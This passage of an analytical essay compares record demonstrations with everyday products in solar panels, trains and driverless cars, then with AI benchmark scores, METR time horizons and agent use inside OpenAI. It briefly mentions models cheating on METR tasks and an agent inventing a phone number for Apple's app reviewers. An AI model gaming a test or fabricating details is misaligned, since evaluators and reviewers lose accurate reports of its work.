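Between 1980 and 2012 the efficiency of a typical silicon panel rose from 8% to 15.2%, or 1.9 times. The cost of making it fell from $29.07 to $1.08 per watt in 2015 dollars, or 27 times. The cost model of Kavlak and colleagues makes the difference easy to follow. Leaving out a small correction for the gaps between cells, it comes to

C = (s + m + f) / (0.1 × η × y)

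where C is cost per watt and s, m and f are the costs of silicon, other materials and running the factory, all per square centimetre of cell. The 0.1 is the power of the test light in watts per square centimetre, η is efficiency, and y is the share of production that comes out without faults.

Cost per watt is inversely proportional to efficiency, so raising efficiency from 8% to 15.2% with nothing else changed would have cut the cost by 47%, to about $15 a watt. But silicon also fell from $126 to $26 a kilogram, and manufacturers sliced it thinner and wasted less, so each square centimetre of cell needed 0.09 grams instead of 0.58. Together these changes cut the cost of silicon per square centimetre from 7.3 cents to about 0.24 cents, a factor of 30. The share of good output rose from 75% to 95%, and the typical factory grew from 1 megawatt of panels a year to 1,000.

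Efficiency was still the largest single cause of the fall in cost. Kavlak and colleagues, whose method divides up the effects of simultaneous changes, attribute almost 25% of the fall to it. A forecaster with only the efficiency curve would have missed the rest.

Panel prices kept falling after 2012. ITRPV gives an average of $0.09 per watt at the end of 2025, and finds that since 1976 the price has fallen by about 26% with each doubling of the total quantity shipped. Philipps and Warmuth get 26.7%. A glut of panels explains part of the steep drop in 2023 and 2024. At the 2025 rate of shipments, the next doubling of the total would take about four and a half years. Higher efficiency alone could not lower prices nearly as much, since even a panel at silicon's physical limit would need only 20% less area per watt than the average TOPCon panel of 2025.

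Panels are now a small part of what a homeowner pays for a solar system. Lawrence Berkeley found that the installed price of solar systems fell by 70–80% over two decades, and that labour, permits, sales costs, profit and other equipment make up roughly 80% of the current price. More efficient panels reduce some of these costs, because a system needs fewer panels and therefore less mounting and roof work. They also let a household fit more power onto the same roof, and the size of the typical American home system rose closely in line with panel efficiency after 2010.

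### Trains

On 3 April 2007 the French train TGV V150 reached 574.8 km/h (357 mph) on a new line east of Paris. The line opened two months later with a top speed of 320 km/h. French passenger trains still run below the speed that a French locomotive reached in 1955.

| Year | Record for a train on rails | Fastest French passenger service | Ratio | First passenger service at the record speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
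| 1955 | 331 km/h | About 140 km/h | 2.4 | 2008, in China |
| 1981 | 380 km/h | 260 km/h | 1.5 | None by the end of 2025 |
| 1990 | 515 km/h | 300 km/h | 1.7 | None by the end of 2025 |
| 2007 | 575 km/h | 320 km/h | 1.8 | None by the end of 2025 |

From 1981 to 2007, the rail speed record rose by half and the service speed by less than a quarter, but the ratio of record to service speed stayed in a fairly narrow band. A forecaster in 1990 who knew what the 2007 record would be, and divided it by the 1990 ratio, would have predicted passenger trains at 335 km/h, only 5% too fast. The lag between a record and passenger service at the same speed is much less useful for forecasting. Japan's first Shinkansen, or bullet train, matched the Berlin railcar's 1903 record after 61 years. Passenger service took 53 years to match the 1955 record, and by the end of 2025 it had still not matched the 1981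 record after 44 years.

The V150 was built from real TGV parts, but it could not have run in regular service. It had two power cars, like a normal TGV of that type, but three coaches instead of eight, with extra motors under the coaches. It had 19.6 megawatts of power, compared with 9.3 for the normal train, and about three times as much power per tonne. Engineers also fitted larger wheels, raised the supply voltage from 25,000 to 31,000 volts, and ran the train with no others on the line.

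They also tightened the overhead wire. The arm that collects current pushes the wire upwards and sends a wave along it. If the train catches up with that wave, the arm loses proper contact. The speed of the wave is

c = √(T/μ)

where T is the tension in the wire and μ is its mass per metre. For a copper wire of about 1.33 kg per metre, the normal tension of 25 kilonewtons gives roughly 490 km/h. The French team used 40, which gives roughly 620. A railway that wanted to do this every day would have to rebuild the wire and its supports along hundreds of kilometres of track, and then pay for the wear.

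Unlike the V150, service trains need seats for several hundred people, brakes that can stop the train within the distance the signals allow, tolerable noise for people who live near the line, and an acceptable electricity bill. At high speed, air resistance grows with roughly the square of speed, so each kilometre at 575 km/h takes about three times as much energy as at 320. Even a planned service speed can be too optimistic. China's CRH380 trains were named for a planned 380 km/h, and one version reached 487 in tests, but they ran at 300 when the Beijing–Shanghai line opened in 2011. The limit on that line rose to 350 only in 2017, with newer trains.

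The CR450 train, which China unveiled in December 2024, is a better guide to the speed passengers will get because its designers started from a service speed. They aimed for 400 km/h in service and 450 in tests, a ratio of about 1.1. A train of the older design would meet about 31% more air resistance at 400 km/h than at 350. The developers say they cut total resistance by 22%, which would keep energy use per kilometre at 400 km/h almost the same as the older design's at 350. In October 2025 a prototype reached 453 km/h. The prototypes still had to complete 600,000 km of trials before carrying passengers, and Chinese state media expected service to begin in 2026.

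A train running at a steady 400 km/h would cover the 1,318 km from Beijing to Shanghai in 28 minutes less than one running at 350 km/h. The saving would be useful on a busy line, but it is small for a new generation of trains, and each stop would reduce it further.

Magnetic levitation removes the wheels and the overhead wire, and its records are closer to its service speeds than those of conventional trains. A train on the Shanghai airport line reached 501 km/h in 2003, and from 2004 the line carried passengers at up to 431 km/h. Japan's L0 maglev set the record for any passenger train, 603 km/h, in April 2015, and stayed above 600 km/h for about eleven seconds. Its operator plans to run it at 505 km/h, which would make the record about 1.2 times the service speed.

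Maglev trains have been fast enough for years, but adoption has been difficult. The Shanghai line is only 30 km long, and in 2021 its operator cut the top speed to 300 km/h, slower than ordinary Chinese high-speed trains. The Japanese line needs about 250 km of new tunnels between Tokyo and Nagoya. The railway had promised to open it in 2027 but gave up that date in 2024, and now expects the mid-2030s at the earliest.

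### Driverless cars

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles, while they worked the accelerator and brake. The same year, Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich took a Mercedes to Denmark and back that controlled both its steering and its speed, at times exceeding 175 km/h. The car did about 95% of the driving, and a person took over every 9 km on average.

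By 1995, the share of driving done without human help had reached 98.2 percent, or 95 percent on the German figure. The first public taxi service without a driver started 25 years later, so a plot of that share would have made the work look nearly finished when it was not.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the next demonstrations, offering prizes for driverless cars. In its first desert race, in 2004, the best car covered just over 7 miles of a roughly 140-mile course. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. The 2007 race took place on the streets of a closed air base in California, where the cars had to obey traffic rules among other robots and hired human drivers. Six of the eleven finalists completed the roughly 60-mile course, and Carnegie Mellon's winning car averaged about 14 mph.

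Google hired several leading people from these teams and started its own project in 2009. One of its first goals was to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without a person having to take over, which the team achieved in 2010. The team could try each route as often as it liked and needed only one clean run on each, so the test didn't show how reliably the car could repeat them. Within a few years, companies were announcing dates for the release of driverless cars.

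| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Google, 2012: ordinary people will use driverless cars within five years | Waymo, as the project is now called, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Ford, 2016: cars without a steering wheel or pedals in ride-hailing fleets by 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI shut down in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017: a driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began paid driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
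| Waymo, early 2018: a public taxi service by the end of the year | It opened in December 2018, mostly with an employee behind the wheel |
| Tesla, 2019: a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Its first paid rides began in Austin in June 2025, with an employee on board |

Waymo launched its taxi service in 2018, as it had forecast, but the cars still had human safety drivers. Even so, it came much closer to its forecast than the others did to theirs. The forecasters had the cars and the data, and some had won DARPA's races for driverless vehicles.

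#### The last few per cent

Passengers need a car to go a long way between serious failures. The share driven without help instead measures typical driving, which was never the main problem. American drivers have roughly one crash reported to the police every 500,000 miles, or one in nearly 40 years at normal mileage. Dickmanns's car needed help about every 5.6 miles. Going from 5.6 miles to 500,000 means increasing the distance between failures about 90,000 times, which takes between 16 and 17 doublings. Over the 25 years from 1995 to 2020, that is one doubling every 18 months.

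This overstates the improvement needed, because most of the takeovers in 1995 probably did not prevent a crash. If one in a hundred did, the distance still had to grow about 900-fold, or almost ten doublings. On a chart of the share driven without help, nearly all of those doublings would fall within the last few percentage points below 100%.

Rare failures are also slow to measure. If fatal crashes happen at a rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, a company with no fatal crashes needs

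n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. The RAND Corporation published a similar calculation in 2016 and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than eleven years to cover 250 million miles, and after a major software change the earlier miles might no longer count.

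A single bad crash can end a driverless-car programme. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and Uber sold its driverless unit less than three years later. In October 2023 a car with a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, although the company's cars had by then driven more than 5 million miles without a driver, nearly all of them uneventful.

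#### Paid service

By February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It gave about 15 million rides in 2025 and had about 2,500 cars late that year. In China, Baidu reported a peak of 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. These are products with paying customers, but they still account for a tiny part of road travel. Waymo's first 127 million miles without a driver, completed by September 2025, equal the distance that all drivers in the United States together cover in about 20 minutes.

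Those miles are enough to draw some conclusions about injuries, but too few to settle whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had about 80% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 90% fewer with serious injuries. A company's analysis of its own safety deserves some suspicion, but the difference is large, and Waymo publishes the underlying crash data.

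The remaining failures tend to come in groups. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights at once. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests came in at once that cars stood still in the road, and Waymo paused the service. The same month Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 cars after some had driven past stopped school buses. Unlike one human driver's mistake, a fault in shared software can be repeated across the fleet in every city.

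The lag for driverless cars depends on which demonstration it is measured from. Public service in 2020 came 25 years after the long drives of 1995, 13 years after the city race and 10 years after Google's ten routes. None of these lags helps much in predicting when the next step will come, such as a car that a family can buy and sleep in while it drives.

### Which records products can follow

| Technology | Ratio of record to product | Lag |
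|---|---|---|
| Silicon panels | Fell from 1.9 in 2003 to between 1.1 and 1.2 in 2026 | 26 and 27 years for the best panels |
| Trains on rails | 1.5 to 1.8 in France since 1981 | 61 years, 53 years, and more than 44 |
| Driverless cars | No useful ratio: the product has to be far more reliable than the early records | 10 to 25 years, depending on the demonstration |

A record is a better guide to a product's performance when the machine that set it belongs to the same design family. Longi makes its record cells from the same material as its commercial ones and at a similar size, whereas a 0.05 cm² perovskite cell is much less like any rooftop panel. Sharing parts with a record machine doesn't ensure that a product will match its performance. Alstom used the V150 to test motors that it later put in its AGV trains, but those trains carry passengers in Italy at 300 km/h, well below the V150's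 record speed. Similarly, the Convair 880 used the F-104's engine but was slower than the F-104.

For ordinary products, the cost of matching an old record matters more than how far the record has since moved. Nobody beat UNSW's 25% silicon cell between 1999 and 2014, but in those years manufacturers were learning to make good cells cheaply, which is why panels could later catch up. A chart of records would not have shown this progress. By 2025 buyers paid almost no extra for the more efficient types of panel. In driverless cars, Waymo said in 2017 that it had cut the cost of its main laser sensor by 90%, from about $75,000, but the cost of proving that a car was safe did not fall nearly as fast. Because of air resistance, a train will always use far more energy at 575 km/h than at 320 km/h unless it runs in a vacuum.

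For ordinary products to follow records, users also have to want more of what the chart measures. Almost every buyer of solar panels gains from higher efficiency, since it spreads the cost of glass, land and labour over more watts. Rail passengers gain less from each extra 50 km/h than from the one before. With driverless cars, most of the value to the user comes once nobody needs to watch the road. Raising the share of driving done without help from 95% to 99% makes a long drive less tiring, but the person still has to stay awake and watch.

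Tandem solar cells, which stack a perovskite layer on silicon to use more of the spectrum, are the next test of how closely products follow records. In 2026 Longi's record tandem efficiencies were 35.2% for a cell of 1 cm², 34.3% for one of 261 cm², and 29.4% for a panel of 1.7 m². Buyers would want such panels, and the large cell is nearly as efficient as the small one. But solar panels have to last about 20 years, and Green and colleagues mark the perovskite cell results in their 2025 tables as initial performance or as untested for stability. Nobody yet knows what a durable tandem panel will cost. ITRPV puts the start of mass production at around 2027 in its summary and after 2028 in a later chapter, which also describes the date as "extremely difficult to predict".

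## What a top AI score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score AI systems. Many charts of AI progress keep only the best score that anyone had achieved by each date, which makes them envelope curves like the ones for speed. The height of such a chart at date t is

E(t) = max S(m, s)

where S is the score and the maximum runs over every model m and test setup s that someone has tried by then. The test setup is everything the testers add to the model: the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. The line can therefore rise because a company built a better model, or because somebody ran an old one with more money or a better memory. For an AI model, the equivalent of the V150's larger wheels and tighter wire may be a few lines of settings.

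### ARC-AGI and the price of a record

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks meant to test whether an AI system can learn something new as efficiently as a person can, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series. Each task in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

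OpenAI previewed its o3 model in December 2024. On ARC-AGI-1, the preview scored 75.7% drawing on six attempts at each task and 87.5% drawing on 1,024. OpenAI had not set a price for it, so estimates of the cost per task differ by a factor of ten. In April 2025, OpenAI released a different version, which it had tuned for use in products and ran with less computing power.

| Model | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
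|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | About $3,000 to over $30,000 |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | About $20 to $200 |
| Released o3, medium effort | April 2025 | 53% | A few dollars at most |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | About $12 |

The preview's December 2024 score badly overstated the performance of the product that followed in April. But a year after the preview, a model that anyone could pay to use passed that score for less than a hundredth of the lowest estimate of the preview's cost. That lag was short compared with the one in solar power, where silicon panels took 27 years to match the 25% cell.

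The preview's record came from spending more, but on ARC-AGI-3, the current version, the setup has mattered more than the budget. The benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, guess the goal and plan. People can solve all of the games. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the two settings that raised the scores. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, and the other compressed the record of a long game to fit in the model's working memory. In one game, Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's setup, while no leading model had got past the first level with the official one.

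ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, in both setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves its reasoning and compresses long conversations, much as OpenAI did in July. The costs below are for a full run of the benchmark.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | Adapted setup | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
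| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The best scores here did not cost the most. More reasoning led to fewer moves and a lower cost, and the adapted setup was cheaper at every level of effort. The 99.9% is the highest of several nearly equal results. The difference between 98.4% and 99.9% may be chance, since more effort did not raise the score in the adapted setup. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% in its opening paragraph.

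The same thing happened in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapted setup and 70.3% in the standard one. The new model beat the old one by 0.1 points on a chart of top scores, but by 7.6 points in the standard setup. The adapted score had reached its maximum, so only the standard score could still show progress.

OpenAI sells access to the two settings, so a developer who turns them on gets something close to the adapted setup. That makes the adapted score more than a demonstration. The standard setup is useful for comparison because it tests every company's model the same way. Neither score describes what an ordinary user gets, because few people use these models to play unfamiliar puzzle games. Readers need to know which setup produced the 100% and which produced the 70.3%, but a chart of best scores usually leaves that out.

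### How METR measures a time horizon

The most quoted curve in AI forecasting plots the time horizons of AI models, in hours, as estimated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the estimation procedure.

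The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a computer can score. For most of them, METR pays skilled people with an average of about five years' experience to do the task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Each model attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on time and computing. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and rescore them.

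METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

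t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

At 80% success, (1 − p)/p is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. These imply a β of about 0.81, which determines the rest of the curve.

| Success rate | Length of task for GPT-5 |
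|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolated from the fitted curve, so they deserve little weight. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. Still, the table shows how much the headline horizon depends on the choice of a 50% success rate. For a user who needs the work to be right 19 times out of 20, the same model and data give a horizon of minutes.

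The ratio between the two published horizons also varies by model. It was 5.5 for GPT-5 and 14 for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizons METR estimated in February 2026 at 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%. (METR corrected an error in its fitting the next month, so the exact figures have changed.) METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the 50% trend is a fair guide to how fast the 80% horizon is growing, though a poor guide to how long it is.

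A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on each task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would not have helped on the tasks it always failed.

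### Twenty-seven hours

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November, gives the latest figures. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about one hour.

At 80% success the horizon would be much shorter. GPT-5's ratio would reduce 27 hours to about five, and the early ratio for Opus 4.6 would reduce it to two, though the true ratio for the newest models could lie outside that range. METR also tests only models that the public can use, and warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable ones. The curve therefore tracks the best public models and leaves out any more capable ones that companies have withheld.

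Human completion times are the weakest part of the measurement for tasks this long. In January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite longer than eight hours, and used estimates for the others. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model, was 2.3 times the central figure. By May, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the November report needed new tasks.

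ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to see how much the human completion times matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Counting the attempts in which people failed would raise horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 amounts to a little over four months of progress. Forecasters can therefore trust the slope of the line much more than its height. The slope could still be biased, though, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people.

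A steady doubling in task length suggests that each tenfold increase is an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming this. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A model could therefore go from three minutes to 30 with a small improvement but need a large one to go from 30 minutes to five hours, and the chart would show the two gains as the same size. Since the later gains were harder, this counts against the suspicion that the recent part of the curve is inflated.

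The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues also tried tasks that a computer cannot easily score. They asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well, but from a lower level, and nobody yet has a good measure of how fast the gap is closing.

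### 372 problems out of about 4,000

METR's results include failures, which a collection of successes leaves out. In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematics by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the success rate was about 9%, even counting partial progress as success.

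Nine per cent is a remarkable rate for research mathematics, and failing on the other 91% does not diminish the proofs. But the number of results plotted over time also depends on how many problems the model attempts. If OpenAI had given the same model 8,000 similar problems, it would have expected about 744 results, double the actual count. A speed record can likewise rise because more pilots try for it.

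Knowing how many problems the model attempted still doesn't show how many more it could have produced results on with further tries. If each problem had the same 9.3% chance on each attempt, ten attempts at every problem would have produced results on about 2,500 of the 4,000. If the model could always produce results on the same 372 problems and never on the others, ten attempts would have produced 372 again. GPT-5's record on two-hour tasks suggests that the truth lies between these extremes, but one attempt per problem can't show where.

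A mathematician with one particular problem needs to know the success rate on similar problems. Even the 9% figure might be misleading for this purpose, because it depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. A list with many neglected problems would give a higher rate than a list of famous ones.

### Scores that run ahead of use

METR gives several reasons why a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot do a professional's eight-hour day of work. Its tasks are self-contained and come with complete instructions, so they resemble work for a contractor new to the project. An experienced employee might do the same job in much less time. Most real work also depends on other people and has no automatic test for whether it is finished. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

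Clean tasks also make good training material. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is precise enough to train on. Some platforms are now used for both testing and training. Test questions also leak into training data, word for word or in paraphrase. Even without cheating, a company can raise its scores faster than its model's usefulness by training on the kinds of task that are easiest to score.

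Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this into a simple model. The amount that one question tells a tester about a model is

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked or become a training target. The function φ is largest when difficulty and ability match. Questions lose their value as models outgrow them and as they leak, so a fixed benchmark wears out. The formula is an assumption and Esposito and Zhang don't fit it to test results, but it describes well enough what happened to the adapted ARC-AGI-3 score after September.

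How large is the gap in practice? Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published about AI work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the METR-style figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam took horizons that other people had estimated from a general index of benchmark scores, and the companies measured their own tasks in their own ways. If the internal horizons were doubling every 3.6 months too, a factor of 33 would put them about 18 months behind. Naam argues that they are growing more slowly and that the gap is getting wider, which is what happened to airliners and fighters after 1958. Another sign points the same way: none of six models, including the two at the top of the research institute Epoch AI's index, met its standard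 for an employee on its own work tasks, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Scores that fall short of the frontier

Benchmarks can also understate what a model can do. A model capable of a task may still fail it because a website requires proof that the user is human, or because the model hits a limit on the number of requests. In a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, nobody is there to help. The budget per task is also small. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, for about $20,000. No tester could afford to spend that much on each of a few hundred tasks.

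Kapoor and colleagues distinguish how a system performs on average from the most it can do. Testers need many tasks and a fixed setup to measure the average, but they can measure the maximum with a few hard tasks, a large budget and someone who can clear irrelevant obstacles out of the way. Kapoor and colleagues call tests of the maximum open-world evaluations. The agent works on a long task in real conditions, and people read the logs afterwards instead of computing a score.

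For their first experiment, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, which was the easy part, the agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and see the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, when it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The experiment cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on development. Nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether the review had finished.

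This record demonstration showed that the task was feasible, and it gave Apple some warning that automated submissions might soon arrive in bulk. One success is very weak evidence of reliability, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. They also accept that single runs cannot be used to rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. They recommend that testers report the success rate for a given budget wherever measuring it is practical.

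In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what ordinary benchmarks miss. They ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question, and asked how well a user could do by always picking the best model for each question. This imagined user, whom they call an oracle, knows in advance each model's true chance of success on each question.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Best model for each question | Reduction in errors |
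|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X (C++ programming) | 95.1% | 99.3% | 85.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.0% | 99.0% | 82.7% |
| MedCalcBench (medical calculations) | 70.5% | 86.4% | 53.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work at a command line) | 40.8% | 49.0% | 13.9% |
| Average of all 16 | 82.4% | 88.8% | 53.7% |

The headline 54% reduction in errors is an average of sixteen percentages, and it gives a lot of weight to benchmarks on which hardly any errors remained. The average score rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, a 36% reduction in errors. The oracle helped least on Terminal-Bench, the closest of the four benchmarks to practical work.

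Fowler and colleagues get a larger figure, 82%, by also letting the oracle look at several answers from every model and keep a correct one if there is any. (The paper's subtitle says "82% of model performance", but the figure is 82% of the errors.) The method assumes a judge that never makes a mistake and costs nothing. Such a judge nearly exists for code that comes with good tests and for proofs that a computer can check. On multiple-choice questions, however, a perfect judge would give a model credit for knowledge when it had only guessed. GPQA Diamond offers four answers to each question, so ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time.

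Fowler and colleagues correct for the luck of picking the best of many results, which inflated accuracy by up to 8.7% when each question had only ten runs. Most of them work at Martian, which sells software for choosing between models, so they have an interest in finding a large effect. The direction of the result is still believable because models have different strengths.

### One line through 38 benchmarks

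Single benchmarks wear out too quickly for a long curve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, joined 38 of them into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through others that did.

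For their forecast, Ho and colleagues drew the trend only through models that were the best available when they came out, so it is an envelope curve by construction. Capability along this trend rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). They convert this to a roughly 7.6-fold increase each year in the time horizon that METR measures.

Later results came close to this forecast. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Growth at 7.6 times a year would have taken the best horizon to about 29 hours by November 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues found up to 27 hours. The match is partly luck, because the new tasks differ from the old ones and each figure has a wide margin of error. Even so, the simple extrapolation did well over 15 months, and much better than Stine's did for speed. It predicted the best score on tasks with clear answers, which is what the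 curve plots.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a top score is far from a measure of general usefulness. Their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, often lack realism, and cover only a fraction of the tasks that people would pay for. Many of the scores come from outside sources that tested different models with different setups, often unlike those in actual products. A single number also can't show where each model is strong or weak. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The scale also leaves out speed and price, so a model that solved a task for $30,000 would rank level with one that solved it for $12.

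## From AI demonstrations to ordinary work

Of the research tasks at OpenAI that would take a person two to four hours, AI agents completed an estimated 46% without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. An agent is an AI system that works through a job in many steps, using tools such as a programming environment. The estimates come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), a report on work inside the company, so they describe tasks that somebody wanted done.

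Workplace evidence can measure ability (the share of jobs an AI system can do), output (how much more people get done with its help) or adoption (how many people use it, and how much). OpenAI's success rates mainly measure ability.

### Inside OpenAI

Agents' success depended on the length of the task and even more on the type of task. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 13% in March. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users.

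OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over to agents. Suppose agents did only those two kinds of work, with success rates of 79% and 25%. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the average success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Comparing tasks of the same length doesn't remove this effect. A research manager may not care whether the gain came from better agents or better delegation, but a forecaster should, because gains from delegation end when people run out of easier tasks to hand over.

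The two length bands also allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. Fitting METR's type of curve through the bands' midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives 50% success on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. The October figure is about a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR found for the best public models on tasks with checkable answers. The rise from March to October implies a doubling time of about five months, against METR's 3.6. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and the March figure lies well below the shortest band, so only the size of the gap between the October figure and METR's is reasonably reliable.

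Adoption grew faster than success. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, about four times as much as in mid-August. Emberson reports the recent trend in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Interviewees still complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement.

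Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year. Few employers would spend that per employee, and OpenAI does not pay its own list prices. Its researchers also work alongside the people who build the tools. The success rates therefore reflect deployed performance at OpenAI but are closer to a record demonstration for an ordinary office.

### Office and freelance work

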